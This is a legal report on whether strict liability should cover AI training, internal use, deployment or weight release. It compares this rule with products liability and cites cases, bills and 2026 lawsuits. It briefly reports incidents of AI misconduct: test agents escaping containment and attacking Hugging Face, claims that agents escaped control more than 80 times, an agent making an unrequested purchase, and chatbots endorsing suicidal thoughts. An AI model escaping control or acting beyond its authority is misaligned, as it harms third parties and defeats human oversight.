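# Which conduct AI strict liability should cover: training, internal use, deployment or weight release

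## The legal rule and the stages of a model's life

American tort law, which governs compensation for injury, imposes strict liability for a few activities. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the harm it causes, even without proof that they were careless. Courts call these activities "abnormally dangerous" (or, in older opinions, "ultrahazardous"), and blasting is the standard example. Several legal scholars, including Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, have argued for extending this rule to advanced AI. Their proposals mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

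AI involves several activities. A company trains a model, tests it, and sells access to it or gives it away, and then other people alter it and use it. A judge or legislator who wants strict liability has to decide which of these activities is abnormally dangerous, and that becomes the covered activity.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most accident law is negligence law, which imposes liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a text message, runs a red light and hits a cyclist is negligent and has to pay damages. If the driver was watching the road and well-maintained brakes failed without warning, the driver probably does not have to pay, even if the cyclist's injuries are the same. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone owes a duty of care to anyone they foreseeably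 put at risk, with or without a contract, so AI developers already owe it too.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for harm even after taking reasonable care. Someone who keeps a leopard has to pay for injuries from its bite even if the cage was sound and locked. The victim still has to prove the injury and its cause, but doesn't have to show what the keeper should have done differently. That can matter a good deal when the evidence of carelessness is inside the defendant's company and the plaintiff can get it only through costly litigation.

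Strict liability makes even careful people pay for the harm they cause. The usual justification is that care is not enough to make some activities safe. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, a Tech Policy Press commentary in favour of extending the rule to AI, gives the example of dynamite, which is needed for tunnels and mines but may throw debris where nobody expected, however well the crew does its job.

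### The rule in the two Restatements

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges make most of it, so no single text binds all fifty states. The closest is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law published and revised by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A state's courts may adopt a section or ignore it. Two versions of the rule on abnormally dangerous activities are in use.

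The older version of the rule is section 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977). It makes anyone who "carries on" an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm to another's person, land or belongings, even if they took the utmost care to prevent it. The liability extends only to the kind of harm whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck full of explosives blows up, the carrier is strictly liable, but if the truck runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence. The choice of which activity to cover therefore also limits the kinds of harm for which a defendant is strictly liable.

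Section 520 lists six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to the person, land or belongings of others;
- (b) the likelihood that the resulting harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it goes on;
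- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The judge weighs these, not the jury. An activity need not satisfy all six, and one alone will not ordinarily do.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors exercise reasonable care, and if it is not an activity of common usage. "All actors" includes victims and third parties as well as the defendant, so a danger that other people could remove by taking ordinary care may not count. Common usage depends roughly on how many people carry on the activity. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but it is in common usage because nearly everybody drives. Section 520 lists place and social value as factors, but section 20 does not make them separate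 requirements.

Both versions attach liability to the person who carries on the activity, and neither defines where one activity ends and the next begins. This rarely causes trouble with blasting, because the same crew usually drills the holes, sets the charges and fires them. But an AI model's history is longer and involves more people.

### How a model comes into being and into use

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, gives the fullest legal account of the stages of a model's life. Ramakrishnan favours negligence over strict liability as the main rule for AI, but supporters of either rule can use his description of the stages.

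A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A modern one consists of a vast array of numbers, the model weights, and whoever holds the weights can run, copy and alter the model. In **pretraining**, the developer (the party that trains the original model) starts with weights set more or less at random. A learning algorithm feeds in a fragment of text, compares the model's output with the correct continuation, and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly more accurate. Given "The cat sat on a", for example, the model should eventually produce "mat". The algorithm repeats this over much of the text on the internet. The total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the training compute. Developers generally rent the machines for it from a few cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so a second party is usually involved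 from the start, even if the developer gives all the instructions.

After pretraining, a model can only predict what comes next in a sequence. In **post-training**, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to add skills and to inhibit behaviour such as giving advice on making weapons. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Ramakrishnan credits most of the recent large gains in coding and mathematics to a powerful form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers.

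In reinforcement learning, a model has to run in order to learn, and it may use software tools while it runs. A legal definition that covers training therefore also covers some operation of the model, unless the drafter excludes it.

**Internal deployment** is the developer's use of the model in its own operations. Ramakrishnan says the main purpose is to speed up and automate AI research. Developers also use models to test and monitor other models, and he thinks they might one day (or might already) use them directly for profit, for instance to trade on financial markets. Outsiders can be harmed at this stage even though they have no access to the model.

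Release can begin with **staged access**, in which a developer lets selected outsiders use a model before the general public. The AI company Anthropic gave a powerful recent model first to certain parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure. Staged access is meant to let defenders find and patch weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same tool. A developer could also offer different kinds of access, giving trusted researchers the weights and everyone else only a way to send questions.

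**Public deployment** gives customers access to the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own software. Users send inputs and receive outputs but have no access to the weights. The developer can watch for suspicious use, fix flaws it discovers later, and cut off a customer's access. Ramakrishnan calls these protections decidedly imperfect but substantial.

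With **open-weight release** they are gone. The developer posts the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. Anybody with modest technical skill can then fine-tune away the safeguards, and the developer has no means of noticing, let alone of repairing the copies already in circulation. (Weights can also get out without any decision to release them, through theft.)

A party that fine-tunes or otherwise alters someone else's model is a modifier. **Modification** can happen through the developer's API, in which case the developer keeps control of the altered version and can withdraw it. The modifier can also alter a downloaded copy, over which the developer has no such control. In both cases the original stays as it was, and the modifier creates a second model derived from it. If that second model causes harm, the parties may reasonably dispute whose model it is.

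The last stage is **operation as an agent**, in which someone connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A deployer is a business or person that runs a model or agent for its own purposes or for customers. Deployers often write the standing instructions that steer the model or agent. Agents sometimes do things no one asked for. Ramakrishnan mentions an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without being told to.

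| Stage | Who acts | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer, mostly on a cloud provider's machines | Developer |
| Post-training | Developer | Developer |
| Internal deployment | Developer | Developer |
| Staged access | Developer and the outsiders it selects | Developer, plus any partner that receives a copy |
| Public deployment | Developer, deployers and users | Developer |
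| Open-weight release | Developer | Developer and everyone who downloads a copy |
| Modification | Modifier | Developer, if the work goes through its API; modifier, if it has its own copy |
| Operation as an agent | Deployer and its users; the developer, when it runs agents itself | Developer, if access is through its API; deployer, if it has its own copy |

In practice, these stages don't always follow a strict order. A developer may run agents internally months before release, and it may keep training a model that the public is already using.

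### What courts and plaintiffs have done so far

As of December 2026, no court is known to have applied the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to an AI developer, and no complaint is known to plead it. Such a complaint may well exist, because plaintiffs are filing quickly and in many courts, but the prominent suits rest on other theories. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it conceivable that developing and releasing frontier systems would qualify as abnormally dangerous, but warned that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of such activities.

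Most of the suits concern public deployment. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. Later complaints follow the same pattern. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, along with unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival claim. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds negligent undertaking. The first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, the theory used against people who give a dangerous thing to someone unfit to have it. "Strict" in these claims refers to products liability, the law on harm from defective products, which is a separate body of law from the strict liability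 rule this report considers.

Florida's complaint comes nearest in its language. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT is "an inherently dangerous product" and refers to OpenAI's own warnings about human extinction, but both statements are part of product claims. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and two for negligence, as well as fraud and public nuisance.

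Two other suits are about testing done before any release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, which doesn't describe the group's legal theories.

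California followed on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with and training its models, and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) appeared.

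The absence of a strict liability theory here means little, because Sections 519 and 20 concern compensation for people who have suffered harm. California is instead seeking injunctions, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, and the nonprofit is seeking a court order.

### Why the stage decides the defendant

Suppose a developer trains a model and publishes the weights, a modifier strips out the safeguards, and a business runs the altered model as an agent that shuts down a hospital's drug pumps. A patient dies, although everyone involved took reasonable care. If strict liability covers training, the developer pays. If it covers running an agent, the business pays instead. If it covers modification, the modifier is liable but may have no money.

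Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left its control. A developer that releases its weights might therefore be less exposed to strict liability than one that keeps them, unless the rule covers the release itself. Because strict liability attaches to an activity, the choice of stage largely determines who the defendants would be. A drafter could try to avoid that choice by naming an activity as broad as "developing AI", but how broadly to define the activity is disputed, and someone would still have to decide which people a broad definition covers.

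## Activity or product: choosing the body of law

Before deciding which stage of a model's development or use to cover, a drafter has to choose between the rule on abnormally dangerous activities and products liability. American lawyers call both "strict", but the two can give opposite results on the same facts. Several of the suits against OpenAI rely on products liability.

Suppose a company sells access to a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. Security teams use it to repair their systems. The company screens its customers and has trained the model to refuse suspicious requests as reliably as anyone knows how. A criminal gets past these safeguards and uses the model to sabotage a water plant, and people fall ill. If selling access to such a model is an abnormally dangerous activity, the company is liable for the victims' injuries. Under products liability, the victims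 must first show that the model was defective, and it may not have been.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The American Law Institute's separate Restatement on products liability (1998) makes a business liable if it sells or otherwise distributes a defective product and the defect causes harm. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as a loose bolt in one car. A design defect affects every item in the product line. A product can also be defective because it came without an adequate warning.

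Courts judge designs mainly by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than its ordinary users would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits. California's jury instruction on risk-utility, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how likely and how grave the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

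These questions resemble those in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan observes that several central forms of products liability are close to negligence in substance. A plaintiff who persuades a court that a model is a product may therefore still face a long trial about whether the developer could have done better.

| | Products liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale or commercial distribution of a product | Carrying on the covered activity |
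| Defendants | The manufacturer and other businesses in the chain of distribution | Whoever carries on the activity |
| What the plaintiff proves | A defect, and that the defect caused the harm | That the activity caused the harm, and that the harm is of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous |
| What falls outside | Models that nobody sold or commercially distributed; harm from models without a defect | Activities in common usage; risks that reasonable care would remove; in most cases, selling dangerous things |

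### Why sellers usually escape the activity rule

The last entry in the table comes largely from gun cases. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), an inmate had shot Irving Burkett in the head during a 1982 jail break, using a .22 handgun small enough to wear as a belt-buckle ornament. The plaintiffs sued the gun's makers for products liability and negligence, and the federal trial court dismissed both claims. They then pleaded that designing, making and marketing such a gun was an abnormally dangerous activity, and addressed each of the six factors in section 520. The federal court asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether state law allowed this claim.

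The court held that making and selling guns did not qualify for strict liability. Oregon courts had already imposed strict liability for blasting, spraying herbicide from the air, storing natural gas and burning fields, but in those cases the danger lay in the activity itself. Making and selling a gun that works properly hurts nobody until someone fires it. The court conceded that using such a gun might qualify. It also objected that the plaintiffs' theory came close to enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the losses from its products simply because they are a hazard of the business. Oregon had refused to accept that idea alone as grounds for strict liability.

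The Oregon Supreme Court relied partly on *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), another handgun case, in which a federal appeals judge read section 519 as covering activities, such as storing dynamite in a city, that can directly injure people "in the vicinity". Comment g to section 20 of the Restatement (Third) follows the same reasoning. In the line Ramakrishnan quotes, "it is not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous"; the danger comes from their improper use.

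He also cites the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), which is weaker support. A 52-year-old man stole a gun from his parents' home and shot the plaintiff. She sued the parents for negligence, alleging, according to Justia's summary, that they knew or should have known he was dangerous. The court held that they owed her no duty, and remarked that merely possessing a legal but dangerous object does not create automatic liability when someone else uses it in a crime. A developer could quote that remark if someone stole its weights, but the case involved neither a sale nor the activity rule.

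The gun analogy fits open-weight release best, because the developer publishes the weights and someone else later runs the model on their own machine. It fits less well when customers use the model through an app or API. The developer is then still running the model, on its own or rented computers, when the harm happens, whereas a gun maker no longer has the gun when it is fired. A developer that runs agents inside the company is itself a user, and the Oregon judges left the position of users open. The gun cases don't settle how to classify hosted access, and a court could reasonably go either way.

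### Deliberate misuse and the care of "all actors"

Section 20 creates another difficulty because it requires the activity to carry a highly significant risk even when all actors exercise reasonable care. Taken literally, this test excludes the risk from someone who sets out to poison a city, since that person is not exercising reasonable care. The risk that amateurs would deliberately use a model to learn how to make a pathogen would not count either. Only dangers that remain when everyone takes reasonable care would count, such as an agent escaping from a competently run test.

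Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, criticized this assumption that everyone takes reasonable care in *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* (2001), when the phrase was still in a draft. Criminals used guns in more than a million murders, assaults, robberies and rapes in 1993. If everyone took reasonable care, the number would be zero, so courts that assume universal care never consider the harm the plaintiffs are suing over. In negligence law, by contrast, a shop that sells a pistol to an escaped convict in breach of the registration laws can be liable for the shootings that follow, because crime is foreseeable. Geistfeld thought it inconsistent for courts to expect crime in negligence cases but assume there is none when they apply strict liability.

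Geistfeld also explained why negligence liability is poor at deterring careless gun dealers. The plaintiff must prove that the dealer's carelessness caused the injury, and the dealer can reply that the gunman would have bought a gun elsewhere. Where guns are plentiful, that is often true, and dealers who know this can save the cost of precautions. One shop had sold 20 per cent of the traced guns used in Baltimore crimes over ten years and was still in business when he wrote. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to show what would have happened if the dealer had been careful. He therefore proposed a practical reading of factor (c) in section 520, the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care, in which courts would consider the care people actually take when they face only negligence liability, rather than the care they ought to take.

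Once several models have the same dangerous capability, an AI developer could use the same defence as the gun dealer, arguing that the attacker would otherwise have used a competitor's model. The argument for strict liability therefore gets stronger as such capabilities spread, but so does the objection from common usage. Ramakrishnan expects that many more developers will soon be able to build highly dangerous models, and thinks it will then be harder to call the activity uncommon.

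Even Geistfeld did not want gun makers to be strictly liable. Someone who reasonably acts in self-defence need not compensate an injured bystander, and he thought this principle also protected the sale of guns. It's hard to see an equally strong principle protecting AI developers, although those who sell tools for defending computer networks might claim one. His reading of strict liability was a proposal to change the law. He acknowledged that courts had uniformly refused to apply strict liability to the distribution of handguns, and the final section 20 kept the assumption he objected to. A legislator who wants the activity rule to cover deliberate misuse would be wise to write that into the statute.

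### Harm without a sale

Products liability looks like the obvious alternative, since it applies to sellers. But it normally requires a sale or commercial distribution, and Ramakrishnan describes several ways in which a model can cause harm without either:

- An insider steals weights that the developer has guarded badly and uses one of the model's dangerous capabilities to kill people.
- A foreign adversary intercepts a copy on its way to a government agency for classified testing. Developers do make deliveries of this sort: OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, took the weights of one model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.
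- A developer thinks a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester properly. A malicious employee there steals it.
- A developer uses an unreleased model to sell its other chatbots on message boards. The model confirms a psychotic man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother.
- A developer publishes weights for no commercial purpose and without adequate testing. A teenager downloads the model, which induces the teenager to self-harm.

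The teenager's case is less clear if the developer published the weights for a commercial reason, such as raising demand for something else it sells, because the products Restatement treats some promotional giveaways as commercial distribution.

Negligence could cover all five cases if the plaintiff can prove carelessness. The activity rule could also cover them if the drafter defines the activity as, for instance, training a dangerous model or keeping its weights. This coverage is the activity rule's main advantage over products liability.

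Courts could instead interpret distribution more broadly, as some have already done to include leases. Ramakrishnan warns that this could also expose hobbyists to liability, because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product. If a developer's non-commercial release counts as distribution, a hobbyist who builds the downloaded model into an online app has presumably distributed it too. Making the hobbyist pay for the developer's mistakes seems hard to justify.

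The concept of a defect can also be awkward to apply to models that a developer has sold. Developers find a model's weights through automated trial and error, so a question about "an alternative design" may confuse the jury if the complaint is that the developer tested the result too little. And if the developer's employees overlook signs that a customer is planning an attack, the model itself may have no defect.

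Catherine Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan considers probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, answers part of this by pointing out that plaintiffs can base a product claim on the developer's choices, from cleaning the training data to testing the model. Ramakrishnan agrees, but predicts that jurors who are told to evaluate a design will sometimes misjudge how much those choices matter. Better jury instructions might prevent this.

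His point about bystanders is harder to answer. The worst harms from AI would probably fall on many people who had never used the model. He cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a manufacturer whose fertilizer someone had turned into a weapon. The plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer". Deliberate misuse is therefore a problem under products liability too, at least where courts judge a product by what its buyers expect.

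### The case for treating models as products

Unlike the activity rule, products liability has been applied to a chatbot by a court. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal trial court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product to the extent that her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

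The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true and did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. Ramakrishnan reports that the defendants have since settled *Garcia* and four related cases, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms could be products, but a California state judge decided the same year that the platforms were not products and let negligence claims proceed instead. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product. Whether AI counts as a product may vary from state to state for some time.

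A long-standing argument for strict products liability is that defects are hard for injured people to prove. In a 1944 case about Coca-Cola, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court wrote that they can rarely identify the cause of a defect, because they don't know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI, where even the developer may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

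There is also a case for requiring a defect. Ramakrishnan argues that under the activity rule, a developer bears all the costs of harm, while many of its model's benefits go to other people. The developer may therefore withhold capabilities that do more good than harm, such as help with diagnosing illness. Strict liability for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, would mostly avoid this problem, because a malfunction that bad is already strong evidence of carelessness. He is open to strict products liability in this limited form but would prefer to let juries infer negligence from the malfunction.

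A lot then depends on what counts as a malfunction. The products Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design. This works for an airbag, because engineers specify the physical conditions in which it should inflate. If it inflates as specified and the passenger still gets hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers often define safety features by the outcome they want, such as "filter harmful content", so any harmful answer that gets past the filter departs from the intended design. A court could then find a defect in every failure, and a developer that had never tried to filter anything might be better off. The consumer-expectations test could avoid this result, since users who have received an adequate warning don't expect perfection, but it has the fertilizer problem when the injured person is a bystander.

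### Bills and the European directive

Legislatures can decide by statute whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Ramakrishnan describes that right as based on products liability principles.

In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that would make any frontier model a product, even if customers receive it as a service. The bill's definition of a frontier model covers models that can work in at least two areas of human thought and that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control. The developer would count as the manufacturer, except in some cases where another party has substantially altered the model. The developer could not escape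 liability by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of them.

The plaintiff would still have to prove a defect. The court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer had guarded against misuse and theft of the weights, and how rigorously it had tested the model before deployment. These factors concern the developer's conduct as much as the finished model, which partly answers the objection that product law draws jurors' attention away from conduct. The developer would also have to keep records of its tests and incidents for at least six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference from any missing records.

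The bill is less clear about whether it covers a model that nobody has sold. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a model for their own purposes, which would include a developer that runs its own agents. The clause on joint liability doesn't mention a sale either. But the bill otherwise builds on each state's existing products liability law, and a developer would surely argue that that law's requirement of a sale or distribution still applies. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence that says whether a sale or distribution is required.

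The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt matching national laws, and the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

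A product is defective under European law if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Ramakrishnan suggests that similar wording in the 1985 directive is arguably broader than the expectations of consumers, so a bystander may have a better chance than under the American consumer-expectations test. European law may also cover more unsold models. A manufacturer has a defence if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time. Putting it into service means using it for the first time in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, when it has not yet been placed on the market. A developer that used an unreleased agent in its European business might therefore lose the defence, though whether an internal test counts as such a use is debatable.

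### Using both regimes for one model

A single model can fall under both regimes. American plaintiffs often plead several theories for the same injury but can recover their losses only once. The Future of Life Institute bill expressly preserves every other common-law and statutory claim, and the institute has written a separate model bill on strict liability.

The activity rule and products liability could apply at different times. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test before release and damages a hospital's network. If the covered activity includes internal deployment, the hospital can sue under the activity rule. If the developer later sells the same model to the public and a defect causes it to give a customer dangerously wrong instructions, the customer can sue under products liability.

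Activity liability and products liability overlap if offering the model to the public is a covered activity. Plaintiffs would then have little reason to prove a defect, at least for the kinds of harm that make the activity abnormally dangerous. The Oregon Supreme Court noticed this in *Burkett*, when it described the plaintiffs as attempting to "circumvent" the problems with their product and negligence claims. A legislature might well want to let victims of a catastrophe recover without proving a defect or negligence.

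If it doesn't, it can limit the activity rule to training, storing and internally using dangerous models, and leave the models that developers sell to products liability. The drafter would then have to deal separately with weights that a developer publishes for no commercial purpose. Publishing them isn't internal use and very likely isn't commercial distribution, so injuries from the published copies could fall outside both regimes. The statute could close that gap by also covering the release or by making the developer liable for later harm from a model it trained.

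## How broadly to state the activity

A legislator who chooses the activity rule must still define the activity, and several descriptions can fit the same conduct. A company that publishes the weights of a model with expert knowledge of virology can accurately be described as developing software, releasing a frontier model, or releasing a tool that could help someone design a pathogen. Millions of people develop software, mostly without hurting anyone, but very few could release such a tool. Because the judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, the choice of description can end a claim on the pleadings, before any witness testifies.

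### Five descriptions compared

The table applies the main questions from the two Restatements to five descriptions of the activity. The answers are rough judgments, and a defendant would contest several of them.

| Description | Risk of serious harm | Risk that remains after reasonable care | In common usage? | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Low for a typical project | Low | Yes | Very high |
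| Using AI | Low for a typical use | Low for most uses | Yes | Very high |
| Training and deploying frontier models | Disputed, possibly catastrophic | Disputed | Training, no; deployment, arguable | High, across many fields |
| Releasing a model able to design pathogens | Perhaps unlikely, but potentially enormous | High if the weights are public; lower if the developer screens users | No, at present | Real but narrow, mainly in medical research |
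| Running autonomous agents with cyber capability | High on live networks | Probably substantial | No, but becoming more common | High for defending networks |

"Software development" and "using AI" are too broad because each covers activities with very different risks. A typical software project, such as a payroll program or a video game, couldn't cause a disaster, even if a few projects could. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) compares an AI-enabled treadmill with an AI demolition robot, which plainly pose different risks. Henderson thinks strict liability for AI as a category would be a mistake, and he would leave potential catastrophes to legislation for particular domains. This is a good argument against covering "using AI", but not against covering a narrow activity. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also favour several approaches to what can look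 like a single subject.

Social value, like risk, depends on how broadly the activity is described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI a platform technology, which will eventually support practically all economic and scientific activity, and notes that American law gives providers of such technologies significant or near-total protection from liability for misuse. If the activity is "AI", its dangers will rarely outweigh its value, but each release is then credited with the benefits of all AI use, including in every hospital and factory. Ramakrishnan warns against judging social value this broadly. He argues that even if fully autonomous, generally capable agents do more harm than good, advanced models for medical diagnosis probably don't.

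A plaintiff who describes the activity narrowly may still fail to establish strict liability. "Releasing a model able to design pathogens" may favor the plaintiff under the six factors of section 520 but fail under section 20, which excludes deliberate misuse.

### Acrylonitrile, fireworks and gas pipes

A leading case on what counts as "the activity" arose from a chemical spill. American Cyanamid, a manufacturer, shipped 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a highly toxic liquid, by rail. The chemical leaked in a freight yard next to a residential neighbourhood in the Chicago area, forcing families from their homes and contaminating the local water supply. The state ordered the railroad that ran the yard to clean up, and the railroad sued the manufacturer.

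In 1987 the federal trial court held the manufacturer strictly liable. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co*, the court gave weight to how close the homes were. It also reasoned that acrylonitrile is so dangerous that shipping it carried a great risk of serious harm, even if a spill was unlikely.

On appeal, the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1990). LexPlug's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co. Case Brief* states that the danger must lie in the activity, here transportation, and that the hazardous properties of the substance are not enough. A shipper is not strictly liable if reasonable care can eliminate the risk.

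Both courts described the activity as sending acrylonitrile by rail past people's homes, so the description alone didn't decide the case. The trial court relied largely on how poisonous the chemical was, while the appeals court asked whether careful people could transport it safely. A plaintiff who argues only that a model is dangerous could face the same objection as the railroad. Weights on a disconnected hard drive hurt nobody, so the plaintiff has to say what the defendant did with them and why a serious risk would have remained even if the defendant had been careful.

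This is a problem for Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School, who calls the attack on Hugging Face "a perfect example" in his Tech Policy Press commentary. By his own account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible. An accident in a poorly guarded test is good evidence of carelessness, but much weaker evidence of the risk that remains in a well-guarded one. A defendant could cite *Indiana Harbor* for that point.

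A narrow description of the activity helped the plaintiffs in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991). An aerial shell at a public fireworks display went astray and exploded near several people, who sued the company that had set off the display. The Supreme Court of Washington held that pyrotechnicians are strictly liable for damage from fireworks displays. Few people fire aerial shells at public exhibitions. If the activity had been described as "setting off fireworks", which families across America do on the Fourth of July, whether it was in common usage would have been a much harder question.

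One judge in *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corporation* (Cetient) wrote in a concurrence that a state statute already decided the matter, and he disagreed with the majority's use of section 520 to call fireworks displays abnormally dangerous. A clear statute on AI can likewise make this argument unnecessary.

The same court had refused in 1984 to apply strict liability to the underground transmission of natural gas. According to LexPlug's *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co*, a company laying telephone cable had damaged a small gas line. About seven years later the line began to leak, and because the ground was frozen, the gas travelled sideways instead of escaping upwards. "Leaving a damaged gas line under frozen ground" sounds far more dangerous than "transmitting gas", but it describes only what went wrong on one occasion. If somebody should have found the damage, negligence law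 already covers the failure to find it.

Judges may remain unsure whether an activity is abnormally dangerous even after they have ruled on it. A Washington State appeals court imposed strict liability over the handling of a chlorine tank, but it also addressed the plaintiff's other claims because it had found the question difficult and the state supreme court might reverse.

### What the scholars would cover

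Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to the training and deployment of AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, but his wording varies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, writes of "training and deploying frontier AI systems", while his magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the "development" of frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. "Frontier" refers to a model's rank among other models rather than its behavior, so a frontier model that its developer could reliably control would fit the "frontier" description but not the "uncontrollable" one.

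Weil accepts that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation, and he doesn't claim that courts would reach his result by applying existing doctrine mechanically. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that his prescriptions are much more controversial than his account of current law.

Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) starts from particular uses of AI. Henson applies the six factors to a tool that used patient data to select people for extra care and favoured White patients over Black patients. She concludes that, on balance, using the tool may be abnormally dangerous. She would restrict strict liability to tools whose use is itself abnormally dangerous, and to injuries to people, land and personal property.

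Her example shows that a narrowly described activity can still be a poor fit for strict liability. The tool is widely used, which weighs against strict liability under the common-usage factor, though Henson proposes dropping that factor for AI, along with the one on whether the activity suits its location. Care might also remove most of the danger, since a developer can check which patients the tool selects before hospitals rely on it. Henson answers that AI is too unpredictable for its makers to foresee the harm. That seems more convincing for a general-purpose model than for a tool with one job.

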